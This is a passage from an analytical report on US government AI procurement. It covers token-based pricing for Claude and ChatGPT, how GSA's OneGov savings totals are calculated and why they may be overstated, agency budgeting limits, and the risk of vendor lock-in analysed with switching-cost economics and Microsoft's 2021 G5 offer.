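The same model can also produce very different bills, because customers can set how much effort Claude puts into a request. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) argues that this setting affects the bill more than the choice of model does. eesel sells customer-service AI at a fixed monthly price, so it has an interest in making token bills look alarming, but it is right that a bill can rise even if the price per token stays the same.

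Tools add tokens to a request. Anthropic's instructions for letting Claude operate a web browser, for example, add about 6,600 input tokens before Claude reads any pages. At the discounted price for Opus 5.5, that costs about 1.6 cents per request, or about $16,000 for a million requests.

Finally, models differ in how often their work is good enough to use. Suppose one model costs 41 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten, while another costs 30 cents and succeeds six times in ten. If staff rerun failed attempts until they succeed, a usable summary costs an average of about 46 cents from the first model and 50 cents from the second. These figures leave out the time staff spend finding the failures, which will usually cost more than the tokens.

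The sensible way to compare the offers is to run the same sample of an agency's own work through both models and compare the bills. Neither offer has a minimum spend, so an agency can do this cheaply. OpenAI has promised usage estimates and spending controls, which should help, but its estimates can't replace this test.

### How much governments use Claude

Under the $1 offer, the same employees could use Claude 20 times as much at no extra cost to their agency. Such an increase would now cost the agency more. Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations now use Claude, that use across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year, and that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February.

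Anthropic did not publish the numbers behind this growth, and both starting points were probably low. A year earlier, the $1 offer was about two months old. Claude for Government did not become generally available until 30 September 2026, so it may have had few users in February. The growth is still impressive, given that GSA kept Claude off the Schedule for about a month in early 2026.

It is also unclear what Anthropic counted. An "organisation" could be a cabinet department or a town clerk's office, and the United States has tens of thousands of local governments. "Usage" could mean people, conversations or tokens. If it means tokens, which agencies now pay for, a few software agents could account for much of the 20-fold increase.

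OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. In August its spokesperson cited more than a million government users, but in September OpenAI said only that more than a million government employees "already have access" to ChatGPT. That is a weaker claim if some of them never open it.

Anthropic's most detailed example comes from Utah, which gave Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to 34 developers in 10 state agencies. By the end of a four-week pilot, 71% of them, or about 24 people, reported saving at least 20 hours. That would be a large gain, but the hours are the developers' own estimates, and Anthropic did not say how many tokens they used.

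## What agencies pay and how much they save

Agencies now pay for tokens, so a department's bill depends on how its staff use AI. A few employees can account for most of the bill.

### A bill for 10,000 employees

Suppose a department gives Claude to 10,000 employees. Of these, 9,500 do ordinary office work and use 1 million tokens a month each, enough to summarise about six 300-page case files. The other 500 write software or run agents and use 50 million each. Assume the list price averages $10 per million tokens.

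| Group | Employees | Tokens each per month | Monthly cost at list price | Monthly cost after 40% off | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 9,500 | 1 million | $95,000 | $57,000 | 28% |
| Heavy users | 500 | 50 million | $250,000 | $150,000 | 72% |
| Total | 10,000 | | $345,000 | $207,000 | 100% |

The department would pay about $2.5 million a year. An ordinary user costs it $6 a month, less than half the $15 licence fee OpenAI used to charge. A heavy user costs it $300 a month.

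Hardly anyone could use 50 million tokens a month by typing questions, but an agent can easily use that many. At each step of a task, the agent's software typically sends the model everything so far, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. If that averages 50,000 tokens, a task with 40 steps uses 2 million. A programmer who gives an agent slightly more than one such task each working day uses 50 million a month.

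If use grows by 67%, the department's monthly bill returns to $345,000, which cancels the saving from the discount. This could happen quickly. If another 500 employees started using agents as much as the first 500 do, the bill would rise to $354,000. If all the ordinary users doubled their use instead, it would rise only to $264,000. The number of people running agents therefore matters more to the department's budget than how often everyone else chats.

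The $10 price is an assumption and probably high for most office work. If 90% of the tokens are input, Opus 5.5 costs $5.60 per million tokens at list price and Sonnet 5.5 costs $2.80. The heavy users' share is 72% at any price if everyone uses the same model, and would be higher if heavy users chose more expensive models.

### Why the bill is hard to forecast

GSA likes token pricing because it "scales with actual use", according to Wilkinson. An agency that finds little use for Claude pays little, instead of paying for thousands of idle licences. But agencies now pay more if their staff use a product far more than expected, a cost the vendor bore under a flat fee.

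Gartner and Forrester, two analyst firms that Wilkinson cites, think costs have become harder to predict. Gartner blames vendors for revealing too little about how they count and bill tokens. Forrester's Tracy Woo is more concerned about power users, who can make successful adoption "both a productivity win and a budgeting challenge". In June 2026 Gartner also predicted that the cost of AI coding would pass the average developer's salary by 2028. At $10 per million tokens, a developer who earns $120,000 would have to use a billion tokens a month for the cost to match their salary, 20 times as much as the heavy users in the example.

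The consultancy McKinsey raises similar worries in *The cost of intelligence*, which describes a meeting at which a technology company's leaders approved a new AI feature and then discovered that none of them knew what it would cost. It says some companies have used up a year's AI budget in a few months and had to renegotiate contracts in a hurry. McKinsey explains that the same task can use very different numbers of tokens each time and may call on different models. Last year's bill is therefore a poor guide to future costs once an organisation adopts agents.

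According to *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026), McKinsey said in an October 2026 report that it expects federal agencies to move from $1 contracts to commercial prices through 2027, just as they adopt agents that use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a simple chatbot question. McKinsey also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold each year.

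These two estimated changes have opposite effects on the cost of each task. If an agency replaces a chatbot with an agent that uses 30 times as many tokens, and the price per token falls tenfold, each task costs three times as much. If the agent uses only five times as many, the cost halves. McKinsey expects total bills to rise because organisations will also give AI many more tasks. That seems likely, but agencies benefit from falling prices only if they keep moving work to cheaper models that do it equally well.

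Capelouto (2026), in *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn*, concludes from two consultancies' reports that organisations have moved from asking whether AI works to asking whether they can keep paying for it. Many can't answer because they don't track their spending. Fierce Network's *AI enters cost crunch era as hyperscalers zero in on affordability, controls* cites a Gartner finding that 11% of organisations did not know their unit spending on AI in 2025. Gartner, Forrester and McKinsey sell advice on technology spending, so they benefit when customers worry about it, but their warnings fit what others report.

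The US Army's token use is better evidence than any of these forecasts. The Army uses Ask Sage, a platform that runs several companies' models. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, eligible users got 30 free days before a token-based subscription began. TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026), citing Wired, says the Army promised its staff unlimited tokens in May 2026, used up its supply by mid-June, and then brought back limits.

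The Army had planned for about 200,000 tokens per employee per month, barely enough to summarise one long case file. But it automatically gave more tokens to anyone who reached the limit, which made the limit meaningless. It was also encouraging staff to try AI on as much of their work as possible, to find out where it helped. The experiment may have been worthwhile, but the Army seems to have budgeted for much less use than it encouraged.

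The sums may not have been large by military standards. TechRadar reports that the Defense Department used 20 billion tokens a day during its 38-day operation in Iran. At the $10 per million tokens assumed above, that would have cost $200,000 a day, or $7.6 million for the whole operation. Even an organisation that can easily afford its tokens can run out if it budgets too little for them.

### Fixed budgets and spending limits

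A federal agency has less freedom than a company to cover an AI bill that is twice what it expected, because Congress gives it a fixed sum and the Antideficiency Act forbids its officials to commit more than that. If the agency's token budget runs out in June, it must take money from something else, where the law allows, or stop using the product until the new fiscal year starts in October.

The change to token pricing came at a bad time for budgeting. The 2027 financial year was just beginning, and agencies had started drawing up their budgets for it in 2025, when ChatGPT and Claude cost them next to nothing. Leffler and Wang, of the software-monitoring company Datadog, advise agencies to measure what each AI product costs and how widely staff use it before deciding which to keep. Datadog sells tools for this kind of measurement, but the advice is sound, because an agency that didn't record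 its use during the $1 year has little to base a budget on.

States face the same problem, and some budget for two years at a time. Gartner's *State and Local Government Roundtable* (2026), which describes a 19 October session for state technology chiefs, calls managing token-based pricing "a critical concern". The session covered forecasting, negotiating contracts and working with finance officers to avoid surprises.

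According to Blake, McKinsey advises agencies to set hard spending limits and to budget at the price they will pay once subsidies end. The department in the example would then set aside $345,000 a month and expect to spend $207,000. This seems prudent, although a budget office may object to leaving 40% of the money unspent.

Limiting use is technically simple. Fierce Network describes a Microsoft dashboard that lets a customer track individual users, set alerts and enforce limits, and OpenAI has promised governments similar controls. If the department limited each of its heavy users to 20 million tokens a month, its bill would fall from $207,000 to $117,000.

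However, such a limit restricts the people who use AI most, who may also benefit most from it. A developer who earns $120,000 costs about $58 an hour in salary alone, so $300 of tokens pays for itself if it saves about five hours a month. Most of the developers in Utah's pilot reported saving at least 20 hours in four weeks. Even if they overestimated by a factor of three, cutting off their tokens would have lost more money than it saved. A department would do better to set a low limit for everyone and raise it for staff who can say what they need the extra tokens for. The Army made the mistake of raising everyone's limit automatically.

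### USAi's new charges

Agencies can also get models through USAi, GSA's shared platform, which was free for its first year. Since September 2026 they have paid a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to GSA's web page, which means GSA charges them a fee and also bills them for what the models cost to run. GSA did not publish the size of the fee or answer Will's questions about it.

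GSA says it will pass on its OneGov discounts, so an agency's usage charges on USAi should be similar to what it would pay the vendor directly. USAi's platform fee is extra. OpenAI charges governments no platform fee for ChatGPT, and an agency that wants only one company's model may pay more through USAi.

Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, told a webinar on 27 October that USAi saves an agency months of security approvals and trials, Bracken reports. He said models improve so quickly that this work can be out of date by the time it is finished. He also complained that agencies tend to run separate pilots and solve the same problems "over and over and over again". This is a good argument for a small agency with few security staff, but a large department that has already approved ChatGPT or Claude has less to gain. Palmer did not directly address the new charges, and GSA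 has not published a fee, so agencies can't work out from its website whether USAi is worth paying for.

### GSA's savings totals

Lawrence Hale and Kyra Stewart, two IT officials at GSA, put OneGov's savings at $800 million when 20 deals were active, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Says OneGov Is Saving Hundreds of Millions*. GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, announced savings of $1.1 billion for the programme's first year, which ended in April 2026. SamSearch's *GSA's OneGov Achieves $1.1 Billion Savings in First Year* quotes him crediting "the power of buying at scale".

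The total has risen quickly since then, passing $1.6 billion by mid-August (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*). In September GSA put it at about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements. By late October GSA was claiming more than $1.8 billion, according to Constantin.

AI accounted for 83% of the September savings total. OneGov also covers cloud services, office software and cybersecurity, on which agencies spend far more, but these together saved only about $280 million. The AI offers contributed five times as much because GSA counts the difference between the commercial price and the price paid as savings, and some of the offers cost less than $1 per agency.

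GSA says the AI agreements gave about 3.5 million employees access, so its $1.4 billion savings figure comes to $400 per employee. A year of ChatGPT at OpenAI's former government price cost $180. GSA may have used higher commercial prices, counted people who had access to two or three products, or included Microsoft's free year of Copilot. It has not published a breakdown, but the total probably includes a large number of people who had access and seldom used it.

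### How GSA calculates them

A GSA spokesperson explained the method to Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). GSA looks up what agencies bought, finds the commercial price of each product, and calculates:

**saving = (commercial price − price paid) × quantity**

It then adds savings that vendors report, where it lacks data on the purchases. The spokesperson called the result "estimated cost avoidance", and Hale and Stewart also said the savings were largely cost avoidance. This is money an agency would have spent in some other situation. It does not mean that the agency's budget fell or that Congress has $1.8 billion to spend on something else.

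The formula works for ordinary software. If an agency buys 1,000 licences for $60 each and the commercial price is $100, it has avoided $40,000 of cost. But when a vendor charges $1 per agency, the quantity is unclear. GSA could count one agency, everyone who works there, or only the people who used the product. This choice could change the saving by a factor of ten, and GSA doesn't mention this in its explanation.

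OpenAI must now give GSA data on cost savings, according to Bot Mutiny. Such data may be biased, because a vendor that hopes to renew a contract has an incentive to report large savings.

No auditor appears to have checked the OneGov totals, but GSA's independent inspector general has repeatedly criticised one of the databases behind them. This database, the Transactional Data Reporting system, records what sellers sold and for how much. In August 2026, GSA's Office of Inspector General (2026) noted in *The Processes FAS Uses to Ensure It Awards and Collects Accurate Product…* that its earlier audits had found inaccurate part numbers in the system. According to Jamison (2026), in *GSA Watchdog Flags FAS Product Data Gaps Affecting Price Systems*, the new audit found that inconsistent manufacturer names and part numbers had affected pricing records, and that two systems at GSA's purchasing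 arm, the Federal Acquisition Service (FAS), had low rates of complete pricing data.

Laura Stanton, who runs the purchasing arm, disagreed. In a reply quoted in SamSearch's *GSA OIG Audit Reveals Critical Data Issues in MAS Pricing Systems* (2026), she said her staff can match similar items despite the inconsistencies, and that their method draws on far more contracts than the auditors' manual check did. She may be right about matching. Either way, the problem is probably worst for hardware and office supplies, which thousands of sellers describe in different ways, and smaller for AI products, because GSA has only a handful to track.

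An older report from the GSA Office of Inspector General, *Federal Agencies and Taxpayers at Risk of Overpaying for Goods and Services*, makes a criticism more relevant to AI. It concluded that GSA could not assure agencies that Schedule prices would give them the lowest overall cost. If a commercial price is higher than what large customers actually pay, GSA's formula counts the difference as savings.

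### Savings on things agencies would not have bought

The formula assumes that agencies would have bought just as much at the commercial price. For the $1 offers, this is very unlikely.

ChatGPT licences for a hypothetical department of 50,000 people would cost $9 million a year at full price. If the department bought ChatGPT for $1 instead and GSA counted every employee, GSA would record almost all of that $9 million as a saving. But if the department would otherwise have bought licences for only the 5,000 people most likely to use them, the $1 offer saved it $900,000, a tenth of the recorded figure.

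The licences for the other 45,000 employees had some value too, but less than $180 each, because the department would not have paid that much for any of them. Together they were worth between nothing and $8.1 million, probably towards the bottom of that range if most of these employees rarely opened the program.

The token discounts have the same problem in a milder form. After 40% off, the department in the first example pays $207,000 a month for 34.5 billion tokens, a saving of $138,000 by GSA's formula. If it would have used only 24 billion tokens at full price, costing $240,000, the discount reduced its spending by only $33,000, about a quarter of the official saving.

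That comparison somewhat understates the discount's value, because the department also gets 10.5 billion more tokens. It values them at more than the $6 per million it pays but less than $10, a price at which it would not have bought them. Including them makes the discount worth between $96,000 and $138,000 a month. The official figure is therefore the most the discount could be worth, but it is not wildly wrong.

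GSA's method is defensible because the commercial price is easy to look up, while nobody can observe what an agency would have bought at another price. Using the same formula for every deal also lets GSA compare deals and track them over time. Some agencies would have paid for AI anyway, and for them the saving is real. The totals also don't appear to include the staff time agencies save when GSA negotiates once for all of them.

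The method should also become more accurate as agencies move to tokens. An unused licence can add $180 to the savings total, whereas tokens add to it only when agencies use them. GSA will know how much agencies used under the new discounts, and it can calculate the discount exactly if it knows which list price applied. If it publishes token savings separately from those of the $1 offers, the new figures will be more reliable than the old ones.

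In September 2025, when there were 13 agreements, Washington Technology's *GSA's OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025) raised a different doubt about the deals' value, arguing that such short-term offers left it unclear what buyers would gain. That objection was fair for a one-year price of $1, but it applies less to discounts that last 27 months.

### Anthropic's $1 billion estimate

When Anthropic announced its 40% discount, it wrote that the discounts "are estimated to save the government $1 billion". It didn't say who made the estimate, what period it covers, or whether "the government" includes states and cities.

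If the estimated $1 billion saving is 40% of the list price, governments would pay Anthropic $1.5 billion for usage that would cost $2.5 billion at list price. They would pay about $667 million a year if the estimate covers the full 27 months, or $1.5 billion if it covers only one year.

The estimate is therefore also a sales forecast, because a government saves 67 cents for every dollar it spends on Claude at 40% off and can save more only by spending more. By this measure, an agency that wastes tokens appears to save more than one that uses them carefully. Federal agencies would also pay more under the agreement than they did the year before, when Claude cost at most $1 per user, although they can now use better models and the API.

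A government that used this much Claude might have got a discount without GSA. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts with heavy users, and a customer that would spend over $1 billion a year at list price has plenty of bargaining power. If such a customer could have got 20% off on its own, GSA's agreement would save it $500 million, half of the estimate. The full 40% is a better measure of the savings for a small town, which could not have negotiated a discount.

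Even the lower rate of $667 million a year would require very high use. It equals the combined bills of about 270 departments like the one in the first example, or 2.7 million employees, which is close to the entire federal civilian workforce. Most of them would need to use Claude rather than ChatGPT or Gemini. But state and local governments, which employ far more people, can also use the discount, and agents could raise use per employee well above the example's level, so the estimate is optimistic but not absurd.

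GSA has made this kind of forecast before. In August 2025 it announced that an agreement with Amazon's cloud business would provide "up to $1 billion in savings" (GSA, 2025). Thirteen months later, GSA counted about $280 million in savings from all its agreements outside AI. Unless GSA counts Amazon's as an AI agreement, that deal had produced less than a third of the forecast maximum. It may still reach that maximum, but agencies would be unwise to plan around it.

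### How the savings compare with federal AI spending

Dawson, Denford and Desouza found in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* that the money federal agencies had committed to AI contracts rose from $675 million in their 2024 count to $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value, which is what they would be worth if agencies used every option, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* counts contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, so the $7.2 billion covers more than one year.

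The Defense Department has 98.9% of the potential value, which leaves roughly $1 billion for all other agencies combined. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) lists $197 million for Commerce, $138 million for Health and Human Services, and $1.5 million for the Interior Department.

GSA says agencies saved $1.4 billion on AI, which is more than the full potential value of all civilian agencies' AI contracts combined. Some of the savings may come from military purchases, but most surely come from purchases that agencies would never have made at full price.

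Anthropic's estimate looks equally ambitious. Governments would have to pay the company $1.5 billion over 27 months, again more than the potential value of all the civilian contracts. Anthropic can't expect much revenue from the Defense Department because the two are still in a legal dispute, so the money would have to come from states, cities and civilian agencies whose AI spending has so far been small.

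This comparison is limited because the researchers count only contracts they can identify as AI, and might miss an agency that buys Claude as part of a general cloud contract. Much of the money they do count goes to large contractors such as Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, which build whole systems and may pay for models out of their own fees. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) found a quite different total of $5.6 billion in AI commitments over three financial years, with growth of only 6%. That averages about $1.9 billion a year, and $667 million for Claude would be more than a third of it.

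If federal AI spending has really grown tenfold in two years, though, past budgets are a poor guide to spending over the next two years. The 20-fold growth in civilian use of Claude also suggests this, but most of that growth happened while Claude was almost free. The first bills for tokens will show how much of the added use agencies are willing to pay for.

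## How a low first price can make an agency depend on a vendor

An agency that dislikes its first token bill can use less AI or move to a cheaper vendor. Whether moving is worthwhile depends on the agency's switching cost, which is the money, time and disruption involved in changing vendors. If that cost is high, the current vendor can charge more than its rivals and still keep the customer.

### What a locked-in customer will pay

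Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that a customer faces switching costs when it has made an investment specific to one seller, such as learning a software package, and would have to repeat it for another. Sellers know that these investments will tie the customer to them later, so they compete for the first sale with introductory offers and price wars. Klemperer calls the result "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. It works only if the seller hasn't committed to a later price, and the AI companies mostly hadn't when they made their $1 offers.

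There is a limit to what the seller can charge afterwards, because a customer will leave once staying costs more than moving. For a single contract term, the limit is:

**highest yearly price = rival's yearly price + (switching cost ÷ years in the term)**

Suppose a rival charges $200 per user per year, and switching to it would cost the agency a one-time $90 per user. Over a 27-month term (2.25 years), the $90 comes to $40 a year, so the current vendor can charge up to $240 a year. At that price, the agency pays $540 per user over the term whether it stays or switches ($450 to the rival plus $90 to switch).

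An agency that planned two terms ahead would spread the $90 over 4.5 years and accept at most $20 a year extra. But it would have to trust the rival not to raise its $200 price once the agency had moved. The limit also falls if the rival pays for part of the move, for example by retraining staff for free.

### When a cheap first year repays the buyer

An agency that pays $240 instead of $200 may already have saved more than the difference through the low first price. According to Klemperer, in the simplest economic models the low first price exactly compensates the buyer for the high later one. In these models, vendors that expect to collect an extra $90 from each user later will compete for the customer by taking $90 per user off the first year's price.

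The table shows what an agency would pay per user for a first year followed by a 27-month contract.

| Case | First year | Next 27 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | $200 | $450 | $650 |
| Vendors compete away the later gain | $110 | $540 | $650 |
| First year almost free | $0 | $540 | $540 |
| No discount on the first year | $200 | $540 | $740 |

An agency that got its first year almost free would be $110 per user better off than one that paid $200 a year throughout, even if the vendor then charged as much as it could. Lock-in alone therefore doesn't make the $1 offers a bad deal.

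The gain depends on the free year being worth $200 to the agency. If most employees seldom opened the product and the year was worth only $50 per user, the agency will pay $90 extra for $50 of value. Agencies that joined the $1 ChatGPT offer in July 2026 got less than three months, worth at most $50 at $200 a year. The vendor might also be able to charge the extra $90 at every renewal, and by the third the extra charges would exceed the $200 the agency saved.

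Klemperer thinks buyers usually do worse than the simplest models imply. Most of the theoretical work he surveys finds that switching costs raise sellers' profits. Established sellers concentrate on their own customers instead of competing for one another's. Buyers who expect a later price rise also respond less to a discount today, which gives sellers less reason to offer one. He admits there is little convincing evidence from real markets, though a few laboratory experiments support this view.

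Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, acknowledge that competition for the first contract can adequately replace ordinary competition and can even be fiercer than it. The 2025 offers suggest fierce competition, since the companies could hardly have charged less without paying agencies to use their products.

Even if the buyer pays no more in total, a low first price followed by higher ones can lead it to buy the wrong amount. Klemperer gives the example of a cheap printer with expensive ink, which leads people to buy a bigger printer than they need and then print too little. A department might likewise give an AI product to 50,000 people because it costs $1, reorganise their work around it, and then restrict its use when the price rises.

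Government agencies face a further problem because the official who accepts a low first price may not be the one who has to budget for a higher one later. An agency head could report a saving in 2025 and leave the increase to a successor.

The 2026 discounts offer some protection against these risks. Klemperer points out that sellers can exploit locked-in customers most easily when they can charge them a separate price. Under the new agreements, every government gets the same percentage off a list price that businesses also pay. If Anthropic raised its list price to exploit departments that depend on Claude, it would also put off companies and towns still choosing a vendor.

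This protection weakens as the market matures. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which sellers with many existing customers set higher prices because they have more to gain from those customers than from new ones. Agencies that negotiate their own contracts outside GSA may lose the protection altogether.

### What an agency would have to replace

By Klemperer's definition, the money an agency spends on adopting AI adds to its switching cost only if the agency would have to spend it again with another vendor. Much of what that money buys would still be useful with a new vendor.

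**Habits and training.** An employee who has learned to write a clear request, supply the right documents and check the answer for mistakes can do the same with any chatbot. If the agency switches vendors, though, the employee has to learn a new product's menus and which tasks its model tends to get wrong. Most people could probably do this in a few hours, but that time would be expensive for an agency with 50,000 employees to retrain.

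Chatbots let users keep files, instructions and past conversations together in a project. The agency should still have the original files, and staff can copy their instructions into another product, but past conversations are harder to move in a usable form. Shared projects also make it hard for one person to switch alone, because the rest of the office would have to move too. Klemperer calls this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it.

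**Prompts and agents.** Prompts are ordinary text, so an agency can move them to another vendor, but prompts that staff have refined for one model may work less well with another. This matters most for agents, because their errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a 40-step task without error 67% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 45%. An agency that switched models would have to retest every important agent and adjust many of them.

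An agency that switches vendors has to retest its AI applications, but it also has to retest them when its current vendor replaces a model, which Anthropic and OpenAI do several times a year. If the agency keeps its test cases, it can use them for rivals' models as well. The switching cost should include only the testing the agency could have avoided by staying.

**Links to agency systems.** An AI agent that handles benefit claims needs a connection to the claims database. The slowest parts of building one are often cleaning up the data and deciding who may see it. The agency can keep that work if it switches vendors, but it has to replace the code that calls the old vendor's API. This is fairly easy if programmers put that code in one place. If they scattered it through 30 programs, they have to find and change it in each one.

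AI may reduce the cost of switching vendors. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that staff at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, have used AI to rewrite the customer management system at its retirement contact centres. Converting a program from one vendor's API to another's is usually a much smaller job.

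An agency that switches vendors can reuse its work on classifying data and deciding which uses are acceptable, but it must authorise the new product's security separately. A FedRAMP authorisation shortens that process only if it is at the level the agency's data requires. ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government received Low authorisations early in 2026, which would not have been enough for either to replace a product handling more sensitive data.

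Mike Horton, the former acting AI chief at the Department of Transportation, expects vendors to exploit these costs. He told FedScoop that they want agencies to build workflows around their products and be stuck with them when the price rises from $1 a year to "a million dollars a minute". He also objected that the platforms don't pay for integration. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replied that agencies would have to pay for integration even if they bought the licences at full price.

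Murphy is right about the first integration, but Horton is concerned about the second, which an agency pays for only if it switches vendors. The agency would struggle to fund it because agencies spend about 80% of their IT budgets on running and maintaining existing systems, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

### Tillipman's argument

In a March 2026 paper, Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, compares the OneGov prices to loss leaders, products a shop sells cheaply to attract customers who will spend more later. FedScoop quotes her describing the price as "a nominal cost that makes the transaction sound exciting and low risk", while the real costs come later.

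Tillipman thinks agencies become dependent mostly through behaviour. Staff form habits, offices build the tool into their routines, and the agency gradually loses the ability to do the work another way, even if the offer doesn't technically tie it to one product. At renewal, the agency has to consider the disruption of giving up the tool as well as the price of another licence. Tillipman said at a webinar in August that she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her own projects.

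She also argues that an agency's bargaining power is greatest before it adopts a product. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. A vendor that wants a new customer may agree to fix its later price or help move data out, but it has much less reason to agree once the customer depends on it. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, lists weak exit rights and unchecked dependence on vendors among the gaps in federal AI buying.

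This argument about timing is persuasive and fits the switching-cost model. In the example, the current vendor can charge no more than $200 before adoption but can charge $240 afterwards. An agency that secures a later price of $200 in its first contract avoids the extra $90 per user, even if its staff get used to the product.

The emphasis on behaviour is less convincing for heavy users, whose part of the bill matters most. In the earlier example of a department with 10,000 employees, an ordinary user costs $6 a month and a heavy user $300. Over 27 months, an ordinary user's bill is $162. If retraining that person costs $90, a rival would have to be 56% cheaper for the department to recover the cost of switching. A heavy user's bill over the same period is $8,100, so even if moving that person's agents and programs cost $1,000, a rival would need to be only about 12% cheaper.

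Habit could therefore make ordinary users very reluctant to switch vendors, but vendors can make little money from them. The 500 heavy users account for 72% of the department's spending, and they stay with a vendor mainly because of agents and links to other systems. If agents take over more of the work, technical dependence will probably matter more than Tillipman's paper implies.

Employees who change tools readily also complicate her argument. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. FedScoop presents this as a danger of taking away a popular tool, since staff may keep using it through personal accounts. But the finding also suggests that quite a few public employees have little trouble using a product their agency didn't choose.

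### How agencies can keep their options open

An agency can reduce its dependence by using several vendors. If its staff already know both Claude and ChatGPT, they need little training to move work from one to the other. The agency must still build its important AI agents to run on more than one model, which costs more at the start.

A shared platform can make it easier to change models. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and GSA's USAi all offer models from several companies, so an agency can switch without setting up a new platform. The agency then depends more on the platform, but it can still make AI companies compete for each task.

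The 2026 discounts may discourage agencies from buying through cloud providers, because the discounts may not apply there. Work that costs $60 when an agency buys Claude directly would cost $100 through a cloud provider at full price, or 67% more. That is a large premium for being able to change models easily, but it would disappear for Claude once Anthropic extends its discount to cloud purchases, as it has promised.

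The lack of a minimum spend also helps, because an agency can try a rival on a small scale, or move half its work there, without paying for unused Claude or ChatGPT capacity. But the agency would still have to retrain staff and rebuild agents. The $1 offers didn't require any further spending either, and Tillipman still expected agencies to find them hard to leave.

Rivals have good reason to compete at renewal because a customer they win may stay for years. A rival could offer the agency in the example a price of $150 a year, or send engineers to convert its agents for free. Klemperer's theory suggests that sellers in a mature market often don't compete for each other's customers, but the government AI market is growing quickly and none of the vendors can yet rely on its existing customers for income. Competition at renewal should be stronger in 2029 if several companies still sell models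 of similar quality, and much weaker if one of them is clearly ahead.

### Microsoft's free security upgrades

Agencies accepted a similar free offer from Microsoft in 2021. After Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product in the SolarWinds attack, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the government's security. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It let agencies use the security features of its G5 licence free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them, according to a November 2024 ProPublica investigation.

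Many federal employees then had the cheaper G3 licence. G5 cost nearly 60% more at retail, and for years Microsoft's salespeople had failed to persuade agencies to buy it. Former salespeople told ProPublica that every Defense Department customer that accepted the free upgrade, including all the military services, began paying for G5 when it renewed in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same.

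The consultants seem to have mattered as much as the price. Earlier in 2021 Microsoft had offered a free year of a single security tool, but fewer agencies accepted than it had wanted. For the larger offer, consultants worked inside agencies, got the products running and trained staff. The former salespeople said this was meant to make the upgrades "sticky". They also advised agencies to save money by dropping rivals' security products, which made it harder to switch back. Two of those rivals, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they lost federal business.

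Microsoft denies that it trapped anyone. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, said that agencies were free to use other vendors and kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors and needed the upgrade to meet its security goals. Most of Microsoft's critics in the investigation were anonymous former employees, and Karan Sondhi, who spoke on the record, now works for Trellix.

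The free year probably changed agencies' decisions, since so many then paid a price they had long refused. But the SolarWinds attack had also made them more worried about security, and some may have just liked G5. The renewals alone can't show how much each factor contributed. The salespeople's accounts are better evidence, because they describe how Microsoft planned for the upgrades to be hard to remove. Three salespeople said a senior manager had asked for forecasts of which customers would start paying. Microsoft called such forecasting routine.

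The effects lasted beyond the first renewals. In a follow-up the next year, ProPublica reported that a source had shared a 2024 document from the Defense Department's IT agency. It described an exception to the usual rule that vendors get a fair opportunity to compete, which the source gave as an example of how rivals were still shut out. ProPublica also reported that Biden later responded to the fallout from the 2021 offer with an executive order directing the government to mitigate the risks.

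AI companies are in a weaker position than Microsoft was. G5 extended the Windows and Office products that agencies already relied on, and it could replace half a dozen other vendors' products at once. An agency that gives up Claude can keep its operating system and email, and it can choose among several other companies' models.

Still, the AI companies are offering some of the same help. xAI promised engineers to help agencies get started, OpenAI trained users at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Anthropic will help governments use Claude. This help is valuable, but Microsoft's example suggests that agencies should ask whether an outside engineer is building something that would also work with another vendor's model.

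### What the 2026 renewals suggest

Anthropic and OpenAI both offered agencies large discounts in 2026. If the $1 offers had already given vendors great power over agencies, the two companies might have tried to charge agencies more than other customers. Anthropic settled its discount after OpenAI had announced a larger one, which suggests that Anthropic was still worried about losing customers.

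This is fairly good evidence against severe lock-in so far, but most agencies had used the products for about a year or less, and few would have had time to build agents into their main systems. The companies may also be keeping prices low to attract states and cities, which became eligible only in October. The end of the discounts, around the start of 2029, will be a better test.

A rough comparison with Google's low price shows why agencies might stay with a vendor: switching can cost more than it saves. In November 2026 a federal agency could still order Gemini for 47 cents, while an ordinary Claude user in the earlier example cost $72 a year. If moving that user to Gemini costs $90, the agency wouldn't recover the expense within a year, even if Gemini were free. An order placed that November also might not have secured the 47-cent price for a full year.

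A short promotion may therefore be enough to win a new customer but not to take one from a rival. Google would have more success with a moderate price that it promised to keep for several years. The calculation is different for heavy users, because a month of free use could save them hundreds of dollars, although Google might limit how much they can use for free.

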